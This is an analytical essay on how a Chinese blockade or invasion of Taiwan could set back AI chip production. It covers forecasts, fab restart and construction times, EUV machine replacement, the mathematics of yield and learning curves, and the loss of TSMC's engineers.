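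The usual reply is that the estimate is out of date. A reader of the LessWrong post noted that the Arizona fab has started production since 2022, apparently ahead of schedule, and that the United States has been working to make its supply chain safer. In December 2025 Semafor reported that TSMC planned to open its next Arizona plant sooner than expected and to make more advanced chips in Japan than it had first intended. Most of its advanced production was still in Taiwan, however. Another commenter, in the forum thread about whether the setback would last ten years, doubted that fabs elsewhere in Asia would help much, because an invasion would badly disrupt shipping to and from South Korea and Japan.

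The estimates disagree partly because they assume different kinds of shock. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade applies to the destroyed case, what he called the worst-case scenario, in which Taiwan's factories stop and nobody can reach its engineers. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect a quick recovery from a blockade that left the fabs and their staff unharmed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's discussion of sanctions is closer to the blocked case, but their list of steps assumes that TSMC's Taiwanese output does not come back within a few years. If it did, Nvidia would have much less reason to redesign its chips for Samsung.

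### What forecasters expected

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on a question relevant to this dispute, *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030*. They predict the price-performance of the best AI chips (arithmetic per second per dollar) ten years after an invasion, as a ratio to the level just before it. Manifold also has a five-year version of the question.

Without a war, price-performance would rise almost 14-fold in ten years at the recent improvement rate of about 30% a year. Each range in the question therefore corresponds to a number of years of lost progress.

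| Price-performance ten years after the invasion, compared with before | Probability | Years of normal progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 times | 29% | Up to about 2 |
| 4 to 8 times | 18% | About 2 to 5 |
| 2 to 4 times | 24% | About 5 to 7 |
| 1 to 2 times | 11% | About 7 to 10 |
| Less than 1 time | 19% | All 10 or more |

*Manifold's probabilities, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The last column assumes that price-performance would otherwise improve by 30% a year, and the last row combines two of Manifold's ranges.*

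The traders gave slightly more than even odds to a less than fourfold improvement, which would mean losing about five or more years of progress. They gave a 29% chance to the top range, which covers both a full catch-up and a fixed delay of up to about two years. Other Manifold questions suggest they had a destructive war in mind. At one point, traders gave an invasion before 2030 a 35% chance in one market and 43% in another, and they gave a 33% chance that an invasion would destroy a substantial number of TSMC's fabs by then.

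These numbers deserve very little weight because apparently only five people had traded on the ten-year question. Price-performance is also a poor measure of the amount of compute. A lasting shortage would raise prices and make chips look worse than they were. Ten years later, excellent chips could be selling at normal prices while the total number installed was still far below trend. If traders expected progress to slow even without a war, they would have attributed fewer lost years to the war than the table implies.

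Another question, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, allows that a war might speed AI up. Its creator wanted to know whether extra military research would outweigh the disruption to chip supply. One commenter thought it would not, because the war would probably be too short.

### Where the views part

The LessWrong post asks for someone with more expertise to model how a war would affect AI. Such a model would need answers to at least five factual questions:

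- How long would it take to replace or repair the lost fabs and packaging plants, and would capacity in other countries keep growing in the meantime?
- Could new or restarted fabs reach good yields without the people who used to run TSMC's? Yadav and Reason considered an evacuation of key staff unlikely, partly because the rescuers would have to know which people were irreplaceable. Even those who escaped might not be willing to go back later.
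- Would buyers keep their orders and investors their nerve? Those who expect a full catch-up think scarcity would draw money in, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think fear of further conflict would keep it away. Breckenfeld's recession would leave less of it to invest.
- How much computing power would newer designs add to each wafer, and would those designs suit the fabs that were still working? Two years of improvements to a chip that only TSMC can make would be of little use at Samsung.
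- After earlier disasters and shortages, did production return to its old trend or merely to its old growth rate? Yadav and Reason mention Japan's chip industry, which lost its leading position in the 1990s and has struggled to regain it, although Japan lost that position without a war or a natural disaster.

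## How long lost chipmaking capacity takes to replace

A fab that has only lost power can usually run again within weeks, but a new fab takes three to five years to build and bring up to full output. To put dates on the blocked, damaged and destroyed cases, suppose the shock comes in January 2027 and any blockade lasts one year.

### Restarting fabs after a blockade

A sudden fab shutdown usually damages the wafers inside more than the machines. A power cut often ruins wafers that are in a furnace or a chemical bath. Other wafers can wait in sealed boxes, but many steps must start within hours of the previous one, because a bare surface oxidises or picks up contamination. TSMC finishes about 325,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 5 nm, and each spends about three months in the fab, so roughly a million are partly made at any moment.

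A blockade would give TSMC some warning, so it could stop adding new wafers and finish the ones already on the line. But emptying the line takes three months, and Taiwan holds about 11 days' supply of natural gas, so this would work only if the government found other fuel for the fabs and rationed power elsewhere.

To restart a fab, engineers first restore clean air, purified water and process gases. They then pump the machines back down to a vacuum and run test wafers before risking customers' wafers. In February 2021 a power failure in Texas lasted only days. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that it closed fabs belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon for several weeks and cost Samsung alone more than $270 million.

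Taiwan's Chi-Chi earthquake of September 1999 left the fabs around Hsinchu without normal power for several days, and most needed a few weeks to return to near their usual output. After the Hualien earthquake of April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours. The faster recovery in 2024 was probably due largely to the power supply, which held up much better.

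All these stops were short, and there seems to be no example of a leading-edge fab restarting after a year idle. Seals, pumps and lasers can deteriorate, and the foreign technicians who service the most complex machines could not fly in during a blockade. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC has been getting more wafers out of its 3 nm lines partly by delaying maintenance. A long stop might help by letting staff catch up on that work, if they had the parts.

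If the blockade ended in January 2028, restarting production would take perhaps one to three months. New wafers would then need about three months in the fab and another ten weeks before the finished chips could be sold. The first large shipments of newly made chips would therefore arrive between July and September 2028, and normal output might return around the end of that year. Packaged chips stranded in Taiwan could leave as soon as the ports opened, and surviving part-made wafers would fill some of the gap. Even so, a one-year blockade would interrupt normal supply for about a year and a half.

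### Repairing damaged fabs

Damage to a few machines can stop a whole line, because every wafer must pass through nearly every type of machine. In March 2021, a fire at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars, damaged about two dozen machines in a small part of one cleanroom. Renesas restarted production about a month later and regained full capacity three months after the fire. That was fast, but Naka makes older kinds of chip, and equipment makers rushed to help because car factories were already short of chips.

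A leading-edge fab is harder to repair. A very large fab has about 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and so on, according to Semiconductor Digest. After an earthquake, many of these machines need only inspection and recalibration. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, must align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, so engineers have to check them even if they look undamaged. The quartz tubes in furnaces break easily, as they did in 1999, but a fab can replace them quickly if its suppliers have stock.

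Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers and which only ASML makes, would take longest to replace. In normal times, an EUV machine usually takes a year or more to arrive, while many other chipmaking machines take six months to a year. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to ASML figures that VerWey quotes. Orders were already facing delays before any shock. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said equipment for advanced chips was in short supply and that its makers blamed a lack of components.

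TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows roughly how long it takes to equip a finished building and start volume production. In April 2026, Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction was complete. In October TSMC was still moving machines in and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That is at least 15 months from finished building to volume production, even though TSMC had ordered the machines long in advance.

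Recovery time after damage would depend on how many EUV machines survived. If an earthquake or attack in January 2027 spared most of them, Taiwan might regain most of its output by mid-2027. If it wrecked the machines but left the buildings standing, recovery would more likely come in 2029, because TSMC would have to wait for new machines and then install them. TSMC could shorten the wait by using machines it had ordered for new fabs, but those fabs would then open later.

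Packaging plants are probably quicker to replace than fabs. TSMC's own packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, and other firms can do some of the work. Chiam and colleagues note that Nvidia has used the American company Amkor to package H200s, and that Google and Amazon have started to adopt EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. ASE and SPIL, two of the other outside firms they name, are Taiwanese, so they might be out of action too. Packaging also has little spare capacity. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was easing, but in July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

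### Building new fabs elsewhere

If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, other countries would have to build new ones, and how long that takes depends on the country. VerWey found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
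| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

*Fabs built on new sites, 1990–2020, from VerWey's analysis of an industry database.*

The long-run averages understate how long recent American fabs took to build. American fabs took an average of 665 days in the 1990s but 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's took 642. The sample includes small and older-technology fabs as well as advanced ones, and Taiwan's four largest projects took 731 days. These figures also leave out the time before construction starts. Semiconductor Digest puts the whole process, from permits and design to the first wafers, at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, and says one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months to build.

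In an emergency, governments could shorten the preparations. Permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large American fab, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, and Congress could waive most of the requirements. But faster approval would not shorten VerWey's 918 days, which exclude permitting. To shorten those, builders would have to work faster on site, while several countries would be competing for the same specialised contractors.

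A new fab also starts production well below full output. On the April 2026 call, Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in total. In July he said five to seven years, but that included developing a new process. The shorter range fits a fab that copies an existing process, provided its owner still has the people who know how to run it.

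TSMC's first Arizona fab was near the upper end of that range. TIME's *Taiwanese Chipmaker Plans to Build $12 Billion Factory in Arizona* (2020) reported the company's announcement in May 2020 of a $12 billion plant that it would start building in 2021 and complete by 2024. Work had begun by June 2021, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC starts construction of 5nm chip plant in Arizona* (2021). *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of Arizona's chip industry, reports that a shortage of workers first delayed the project in mid-2022 and that volume production began in early 2025. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary says production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to In Business Phoenix's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*. On either date, the fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and about three and a half from the start of construction.

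The second Arizona fab has been slower. In December 2022, TSMC said that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026 (TSMC 2022). By 2024 the company had moved the date to 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). If TSMC meets its current target of the third quarter of 2027, production will begin more than four and a half years after construction started.

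These dates do not show how fast TSMC could build in an emergency. Wei said in July 2026 that the schedule for further Arizona fabs would depend on the market and customers' demand. Demand for leading-edge chips was weaker in 2022 and 2023. A government facing a severe chip shortage would pay for night shifts and settle labour disputes sooner. But building in Arizona was easier in one respect, because Taiwan could supply engineers, spare parts and a working fab to copy.

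TSMC can build much faster in Taiwan than abroad. In April 2026 it announced a new 3 nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2027, and in October it announced another for the first half of 2028. TSMC may have prepared both sites well before it announced them, so construction probably takes longer than the announcements suggest. Still, a Taiwan shock would cut off access to the places where TSMC builds fastest.

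If the fabs were destroyed in January 2027 and builders broke ground within months, then by Wei's figures the first replacements would reach full output between 2030 and 2032. That wait is much shorter than the decade Breckenfeld expected in the worst case, though his estimate also allowed for the loss of Taiwan's engineers. It is much longer than the 20 months in which, by one estimate, other companies could catch up with TSMC, but a company would probably not finish even a fab building in that time.

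Some replacement capacity is already under construction outside Taiwan. TSMC expects its second fab in Japan to start making 3 nm chips in 2028. If that fab and the second one in Arizona each matched the 20,000 wafers a month planned for the first Arizona fab, the three would make about 60,000 a month at full output. That would be a little under a fifth of TSMC's total leading-edge output at the end of 2025.

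### What it would cost

The original Arizona budget was $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, or $600,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. At that price, replacing Taiwan's capacity of about 305,000 wafers a month would cost $183 billion. But the budget soon proved too low. By December 2022 TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on two fabs, and its later plan of $165 billion for six fabs averages $27.5 billion each. If every fab still made only 20,000 wafers a month, replacing Taiwan's capacity would cost about $420 billion. This is probably an overestimate, because the later fabs are likely to be larger and the budget covers more than fabs.

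TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. The replacement would therefore cost about three to seven years of its current investment. ChinaTalk estimates that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, but that figure covers all of Taiwan's chipmaking, including older chips, which AI needs far less.

The companies that buy AI chips could afford even $420 billion. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it on AI. If they couldn't get chips for their data centres, they could in principle redirect some of this money to fabs. Public money would help less unless governments spent far more. The American CHIPS Act set aside about $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing, which would cover roughly a fifth of the lower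 estimate.

Money would probably help more with starting to replace the lost capacity than with finishing. Even a company with $400 billion could not buy a completed cleanroom, because nobody keeps spare ones at this scale.

### Whether capacity could grow faster than before

AI compute would catch up fully only if chipmakers kept adding capacity during the outage or added it faster afterwards. In 2026, they were already expanding as fast as they could.

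CNAS traces the wafer shortage to investment decisions made several years earlier. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had started. Chipmakers remembered the pandemic, when customers' double orders had left them with too much capacity. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100% since late that year. Across all its fabs, utilization reached 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Its 2 nm lines are booked through 2028, as is all the capacity of a fourth Arizona fab where construction had not yet begun in May.

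World production of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew 1.5-fold in 2025, but part of the increase came from filling existing lines, which TSMC cannot do again. A better guide to future growth may be Dean's estimate that AI chip production would grow about 1.25-fold a year once wafers limited it.

TSMC is already using most of the quick ways to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. It is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips, moving some production steps to fabs with spare capacity, and closing two old fabs partly to free space for advanced work. After a shock it could restore this higher output, but it could not make the same gains again.

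TSMC is trying to build and equip around 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. If TSMC succeeds, it will show that fab construction can speed up several-fold when demand is strong enough. But the company said it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, so a Taiwan shock would probably halt most of the expansion as well as existing production.

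It is less clear whether machines would also limit growth, because TSMC has given mixed signals. In June Wei complained of an equipment shortage, but in July the company's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. Both statements could be true if TSMC has secured enough machines for those plans but could not easily get the many more it would need after a shock.

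### How many years of EUV machines

TSMC does not publish how many EUV machines it has in Taiwan, but its output allows a rough estimate. If Taiwan finishes 300,000 leading-edge wafers a month, each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times on average, and each machine handles 50,000 of these passes a month, TSMC would need 120 machines. The true number could easily be 100 or 150, since newer processes use more EUV steps and machines differ in speed.

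ASML sold a little under 50 EUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Replacing Taiwan's 120 machines would take about two and a half years if ASML's entire output went there. That is unlikely, because Samsung, Intel and memory makers need EUV machines too. With half of ASML's output, it would take about five years.

| EUV machines made each year | All go to replacing Taiwan's | Half go to replacing Taiwan's |
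|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 80 | 1.5 years | 3 years |

*Years needed to replace an assumed 120 machines.*

ASML is already expanding. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. It would have good reason to expand further after a disaster, but its suppliers are short of components and would also take time to expand.

At the current rate, with half the machines going to replacements, the last replacement would arrive at the end of 2031. Installing it and bringing the fab up to full output would take a year or more, so Taiwan's old capacity would not be fully restored until about 2033. The first new fabs would be running years earlier, so the loss would shrink gradually. But on the pre-shock trend of 1.25-fold growth a year, capacity would have almost quadrupled in six years. Regaining the old level in 2033 would therefore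 leave the industry about six years behind in wafers, even if no know-how for running the fabs were lost.

### What could accumulate during an outage

The case for faster growth depends heavily on what happens outside Taiwan while its fabs are closed. ASML could keep making EUV machines during a two-year blockade. If TSMC normally took 25 a year for Taiwan, 50 would be ready to install when the ports reopened. Adding them to the 120 already there would increase EUV capacity by about 40%. Over the same two years, wafer output would have grown 56% if it had stayed on its trend of 1.25-fold a year. TSMC could therefore reach about 90% of its trend wafer output soon after installing the new machines.

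That is the best evidence for something close to a full catch-up, but the machines have to run in cleanrooms, and TSMC was short of those even without a shock. In a blockade, TSMC might be able to finish some of the buildings it had already started in Taiwan, if it had enough steel, power and imported parts. Otherwise it would have to put the machines in Arizona or Japan, where it would also have to finish more buildings.

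ASML would also have to keep building machines while TSMC, its largest customer, could not take delivery of them. It might do so if governments or TSMC paid for them. It could instead sell them to Samsung, Intel and the memory makers. Those machines would then not be available to TSMC, but they might still add to the world's supply of chips.

Stocks of South Korean memory might grow less than expected. HBM and the capacity to make it would no longer be the scarcest inputs to AI chips, at least at first. But some HBM stacks use a base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack, made on TSMC's 3 nm lines, so memory makers could not finish those stacks without Taiwan. They could store other memory, though two-year-old HBM might not suit the newest processors.

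Memory makers would probably switch many of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lines back to ordinary memory, which takes only a quarter to a third as many wafers per gigabyte as HBM. But some buyers of ordinary memory would also be short of processors, since TSMC makes chips for phones and computers too. Memory prices could then fall sharply, and the makers might cut their investment as they did in 2023 and 2024, in which case a restarted TSMC could soon run short of HBM. If governments or AI companies paid memory makers to keep building fabs, the memory would be ready when processor supply recovered.

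Data centres have the best chance of being ready when chip supplies return. CNAS says that power was the most common limit on new AI computing in 2024 and 2025, and that chips became the tighter limit in 2026. During an outage, companies would probably finish many data centres already under construction, and power companies would keep connecting them. When chips arrived again, buyers could switch them on quickly without waiting for electricity. But this would help only until the empty buildings were full, and companies that expected a long outage would postpone building more.

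A two-year blockade could therefore leave the industry with more machines and data centres than before, but only if somebody kept paying for both. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the new machines would mostly replace lost ones. ASML's full output over two years would be about 100 machines, five-sixths of the number assumed to be in Taiwan, so even stockpiling all of them would not restore the old capacity.

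The best indicator of whether AI compute would catch up would be the number of EUV machines installed in working cleanrooms worldwide on the day Taiwanese supply resumed. If that number had risen about 56% over a two-year outage, capacity would have kept growing 1.25-fold a year, and a full catch-up would be possible. If the number had not changed, and grew only at its old rate afterwards, the delay would be about two years. If it had fallen and ASML had cut its production, the industry would be further behind and adding capacity more slowly than before.

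## How yield and know-how recover

An EUV machine in a working cleanroom adds little compute if most of the chips it prints are faulty. New fabs usually start with low yields, and a fab that restarts after a long stop may not return to its old yield immediately. At half its normal yield, a fab gets half as many working chips from the same number of wafers.

### Why defects hurt AI chips most

Suppose defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre. A die of area $A$ then has $AD$ defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

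$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

A large AI die covers about 8 cm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor covers about 1 cm².

| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² AI die | Yield of a 1 cm² phone die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 74% |

A defect density of about 0.1 per square centimetre is typical of a mature process. TSMC reported roughly that figure for its 5 nm process in mid-2020, soon after volume production began. At that density, a wafer with 60 AI dies gives about 27 working ones, and at 0.3 it gives five or six. Tripling the defect density therefore cuts an AI-chip maker's output by four-fifths, but a phone-chip maker's by less than a fifth. This is one reason phone processors have usually moved to a new TSMC process before large AI chips.

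The formula underestimates yield for big dies because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer free of defects. A common refinement is $Y = (1 + AD/\alpha)^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger clustering. With $\alpha = 2$, the AI die yields 51% at the lower defect density and 21% at the higher one.

Chip companies also sell partly defective dies with some units switched off. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 identical processing blocks, but the main data-centre version uses only 132, so a die with a few bad blocks can still be sold as that version. Suppose such blocks make up four-fifths of an AI die and can tolerate up to four defects in total, while the remaining fifth has to be perfect. If defects are random, about 85% of dies are saleable at 0.1 defects per cm² and 59% at 0.3. Tripling the defect density therefore reduces saleable output by a little under a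 third, compared with four-fifths if the whole die had to be perfect.

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, losing a third of the flow equals about five months of growth, and losing four-fifths equals about 21 months. Neither loss would be permanent if engineers brought the defects back down. Low yields on an existing process can therefore delay and slow a recovery, but they cannot by themselves make the loss grow.

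### How engineers raise yields

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) distinguishes line yield, the share of wafers that get through the fab, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that pass their tests. Engineers sometimes accept a lower line yield for a higher die yield by scrapping doubtful wafers early, especially when the remaining steps are expensive.

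To help engineers find the cause of a yield loss, inspection machines photograph wafers between steps and flag anything that differs from one die to the next. Electrical tests show which dies failed and where on the wafer they were. If the failures form a ring, engineers might suspect a machine that heats or coats wafers unevenly. They compare wafers from that machine with wafers from another of the same type, cut open a few failed chips to examine under an electron microscope, and then change the process settings or clean a machine's chamber. To save time, they often run test wafers through only the suspect steps. But a wafer takes about three months to go through the whole fab, so engineers may wait that long to see whether the change improved finished chips.

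Yield and know-how recover slowly because chipmaking involves so many steps. In 1996, Appleyard and colleagues counted more than a hundred main steps and hundreds of individual operations, many resting on "art and know-how rather than science". A leading-edge process now has well over a thousand operations. If each of a thousand operations ruined one wafer in 10,000, about 90% of wafers would survive, but if each ruined one in 1,000, only about 37% would.

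Economists usually describe the resulting improvement with a learning curve. If $Q$ is cumulative output, the cost of a chip is

$$C(Q) = C_1 Q^{-b},$$

so every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by the same share, $1 - 2^{-b}$. This share is the learning rate.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how production costs fell with experience for seven generations of memory chips, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate, which is the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output, averaged 20%, with estimates for individual products between 10% and 27%. Much of the saving came from better yields. A maker might throw away as much as 90% of its output early in a chip's life and under 10% later.

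Irwin and Klenow's estimate is indirect because they had no data on firms' costs. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that each firm chose its output while taking its rivals' output as given. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that made several products. It also found that learning was faster early in a product's life.

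At a 20% learning rate, raising yield from 10% to 90% would take about ten doublings of cumulative output, if yield were the only source of savings. Counting from its first day's output, a fab running at a steady rate would complete five of those doublings in about a month and all ten in about a thousand days. A new fab can therefore improve rapidly at first and still need years to match a mature one.

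However, Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because companies deliberately worked on them, not just because they produced more chips. They also found that introducing a new process slows improvement on existing ones, because the company moves scarce engineers over to debug it. After a Taiwan shock, TSMC's engineers would have to restore yields at 3 nm and 5 nm while working on 2 nm and its successors. If the repair work took most of their time, the next processes would come later, and AI compute could stay behind trend even after the old yields had returned.

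### What one fab can learn from another

If a rival or a new fab had to replace TSMC's output in Taiwan, its starting yield would depend on how much of TSMC's experience it could use. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a firm learned about three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each additional chip a rival made. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Since the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, a typical firm gained more experience from its rivals' output than from its own.

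Those results give a rough estimate for leading-edge processors. Suppose TSMC has made 90 of every 100 leading-edge wafers and a rival the other 10. If a company learns 0.3 times as much from a competitor's wafer as from its own, the rival has the equivalent of 37 wafers' experience and TSMC has 93. With a 20% learning rate, the rival's costs would be about a third higher than TSMC's. In a severe shortage, buyers would readily pay the difference.

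But the memory results probably overstate how much Samsung or Intel has learned from TSMC, because memory firms made nearly identical products, whereas Samsung adopted a new type of transistor at 3 nm and TSMC kept the old type until 2 nm. Irwin and Klenow also could not tell how knowledge passed between firms. Engineers might have changed jobs, or firms might have traded information, and both would be harder after a war.

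In the 1970s and early 1980s, Japan's state-owned telephone company, NTT, deliberately passed its memory-chip designs and production technology to other Japanese firms at little cost. Irwin and Klenow quote the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who thought this greatly helped Japan overtake American makers, but they found in their own data that Japanese firms learned no faster than others. TSMC or a government could similarly release TSMC's recipes to its competitors, but the recipes were written for TSMC's machines and would need much adjustment elsewhere.

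TSMC's own fabs abroad would have an easier time. IBM engineers wrote in 1982 that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared causes of yield loss, which had raised yields at both. A 1988 study of the Japanese industry gives less reason for optimism, since yields often depended on conditions in a particular plant. Irwin and Klenow had no plant-level data to test either claim.

Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process from its development site to a production fab, and that the transfer goes better if the two are close together and use the same equipment. In the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery discusses the best-known way of keeping equipment the same, Intel's "Copy Exactly", which duplicates machines and settings from one fab to the next. TSMC can equip a fab in Arizona with the same machines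 as one in Tainan, but the two would still be far apart.

Experience with old processes helps little with new ones. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over to a later generation of memory chips in only two of seven cases, and only weakly. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that chipmakers were more likely to adopt a new process if they had worked with the one just before it, but found no such effect for older ones. So the world's many engineers at 28 nm fabs are a poor substitute for TSMC's. The most useful people outside Taiwan would be at Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own fabs in Arizona.

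### Whether know-how survives an outage

Economists who study forgetting usually treat experience as a stock that wears away. In each month,

$$E_t = \lambda E_{t-1} + q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is new output and $1-\lambda$ is the share of know-how lost. If a factory stops, $q_t$ is zero and the stock shrinks every month. Estimates of the loss differ enormously.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Output collapsed in the 1970s, and when it rose again, each plane took more labour than the old learning curve implied. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its know-how a month, so about 61% remained after a year.

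Studies of wartime American shipyards have given both higher and lower estimates of how fast know-how is lost. The blog essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* cites a 1990 estimate of 15–25% a month by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, and a later one of 3–6% by Peter Thompson. But in the abstract of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson concludes that forgetting was much slower than earlier studies had reported and "may well be zero". He used original records from the National Archives, which let him allow for changes in the types of ship each yard was building.

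For a rough idea of what these rates would mean for a fab, combine them with the 20% learning rate from memory chips.

| Know-how lost each month | Left after one year | Cost after a one-year stop | Cost after a two-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 61% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6% | 48% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 14% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 3% | 3.0 | 9.2 |

*Cost of the first chips after a restart, compared with cost before the stop.*

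At Benkard's rate, a one-year stop would raise costs by about 17%. If all of that came from lower yields, an AI die that yielded 45% before the outage would yield about 38% afterwards, a loss equal to about two months of compute growth. At the highest rate, it would yield 15%, a loss equal to about 15 months of growth. Forgetting would be a major obstacle after a one-year blockade only under the old 15–25% estimates, which later work has undermined the most.

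Benkard's figure has critics too. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski argue that studies of aircraft production mistook other problems for forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas when it was building the MD-80 airliner. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. When the economists added strikes, parts shortages and cases where airlines had parts pulled from unfinished planes to their model, forgetting explained much less.

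These studies are only partly reassuring for Taiwan. Fabs would also be short of parts after a blockade, so their costs could rise as Lockheed's did, but only until the parts arrived. However, none of the studies covers a factory that stood idle as long as TSMC's might. Supervisors kept working on the production line during the strike, and Lockheed never went a year without building planes.

Recovery also depends a lot on where the know-how is kept. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just changed both its product and its production process. Defects per car fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. A second shift started seven weeks after the first and, almost from its first day, made fewer mistakes than the experienced shift. Worker absences had only a small effect on defects. Levitt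 and colleagues concluded that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organisation, not in individual workers.

Ambulance crews, by contrast, lost about twice as much know-how to staff turnover as to fading skills among people who stayed. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) tracked individual paramedics in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Paramedics work with little supervision and have to improvise, whereas car workers repeat tasks that engineers have designed.

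In a fab, operators and automated machines follow stored recipes, much as in the car plant, and those recipes would survive a year without production. Engineers who track down unfamiliar defects rely more on judgement, and a company loses some of that when they leave. If the pattern in ambulance firms holds, TSMC would protect its yields more by keeping its staff than by keeping idle engineers in practice.

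### TSMC's engineers in each case

After a blockade, the recipes, records, machines and most of the staff would still be in place. Forgetting alone would probably set TSMC back by the equivalent of a few months of growth at most, and less if it kept its engineers on the payroll and let them run occasional test wafers. Losing engineers is the larger danger, because some would be called up for military service and foreign chipmakers would offer jobs to anyone who could get out. The first wafers would also have defects caused by machines that had stood idle, but the people who knew those machines best would be there to fix them.

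If fabs were damaged, staff would have to tune the replacement machines. Hatch and Mowery's findings suggest that this goes faster if the new machines match the old ones. ASML and other toolmakers regularly replace their models, so TSMC could not always get a match and would have to adjust some recipes. Much of the process would survive in the undamaged fabs, and engineers could compare wafers from the repaired fabs with wafers from the undamaged ones. Experience probably helps most in this case, since TSMC brings a new fab in Taiwan up to good yields every year or two.

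If the fabs are destroyed, recovery depends on whether anyone gets the engineers out. Yadav and Reason call such a rescue a "boatlift". They meant it mainly to deny China working fabs, and thought it would fail even at that if specialists from SMIC could do the same jobs. Moving all of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees would be impractical, so a rescue would have to focus on a small group with rare skills. Yadav and Reason suggest Japan and South Korea as hosts because both are close, have ties with Taiwan and could take the engineers in. Taiwan would need to hold out long enough to move people, and moving them early would cut chip production when Taiwan might need the revenue to pay for the war.

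The evacuated engineers could add to the world's compute without returning to Taiwan by working in a leading-edge fab elsewhere. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan could use them immediately, but those fabs are small compared with Taiwan's, and replacement fabs would take years to build. Samsung could also hire them, but they would have to learn its process.

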